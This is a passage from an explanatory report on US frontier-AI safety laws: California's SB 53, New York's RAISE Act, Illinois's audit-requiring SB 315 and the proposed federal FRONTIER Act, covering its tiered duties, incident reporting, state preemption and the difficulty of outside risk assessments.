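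Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step". They advise California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also think that early decisions, such as how detailed companies' frameworks must be, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which helps carry it out.

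### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that it draws heavily on SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws have largely the same scope and core requirements, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law exempts universities doing research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

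Illinois had enacted its own law, SB 315, by October 2026, when AEI published *Regulating the Frontier*. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the three laws that requires third-party audits. Illinois may therefore be the first state to show whether mandatory audits work when auditors have no agreed standards to apply.

The federal FRONTIER Act would combine all of these practices and replace much of the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day, and it has not become law. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

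| Developer | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the government |
| Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework and a redacted yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large: more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also submit to continuous assessment by a licensed outside organization |

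The bill would close some gaps in SB 53. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control, so that definition might have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The Commerce Department could restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days at a time on a full finding. Companies could still redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, and the summary mentions no date for reconsidering those redactions.

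In return, states could no longer impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers for catastrophic risk. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but states would lose the chance to try different approaches, as Illinois has done with audits.

The bill would also require the outside organizations to decide whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. If they published only their verdicts, the public could not tell which assessor was right, so they would need to publish as much of their evidence and reasoning as security allows.
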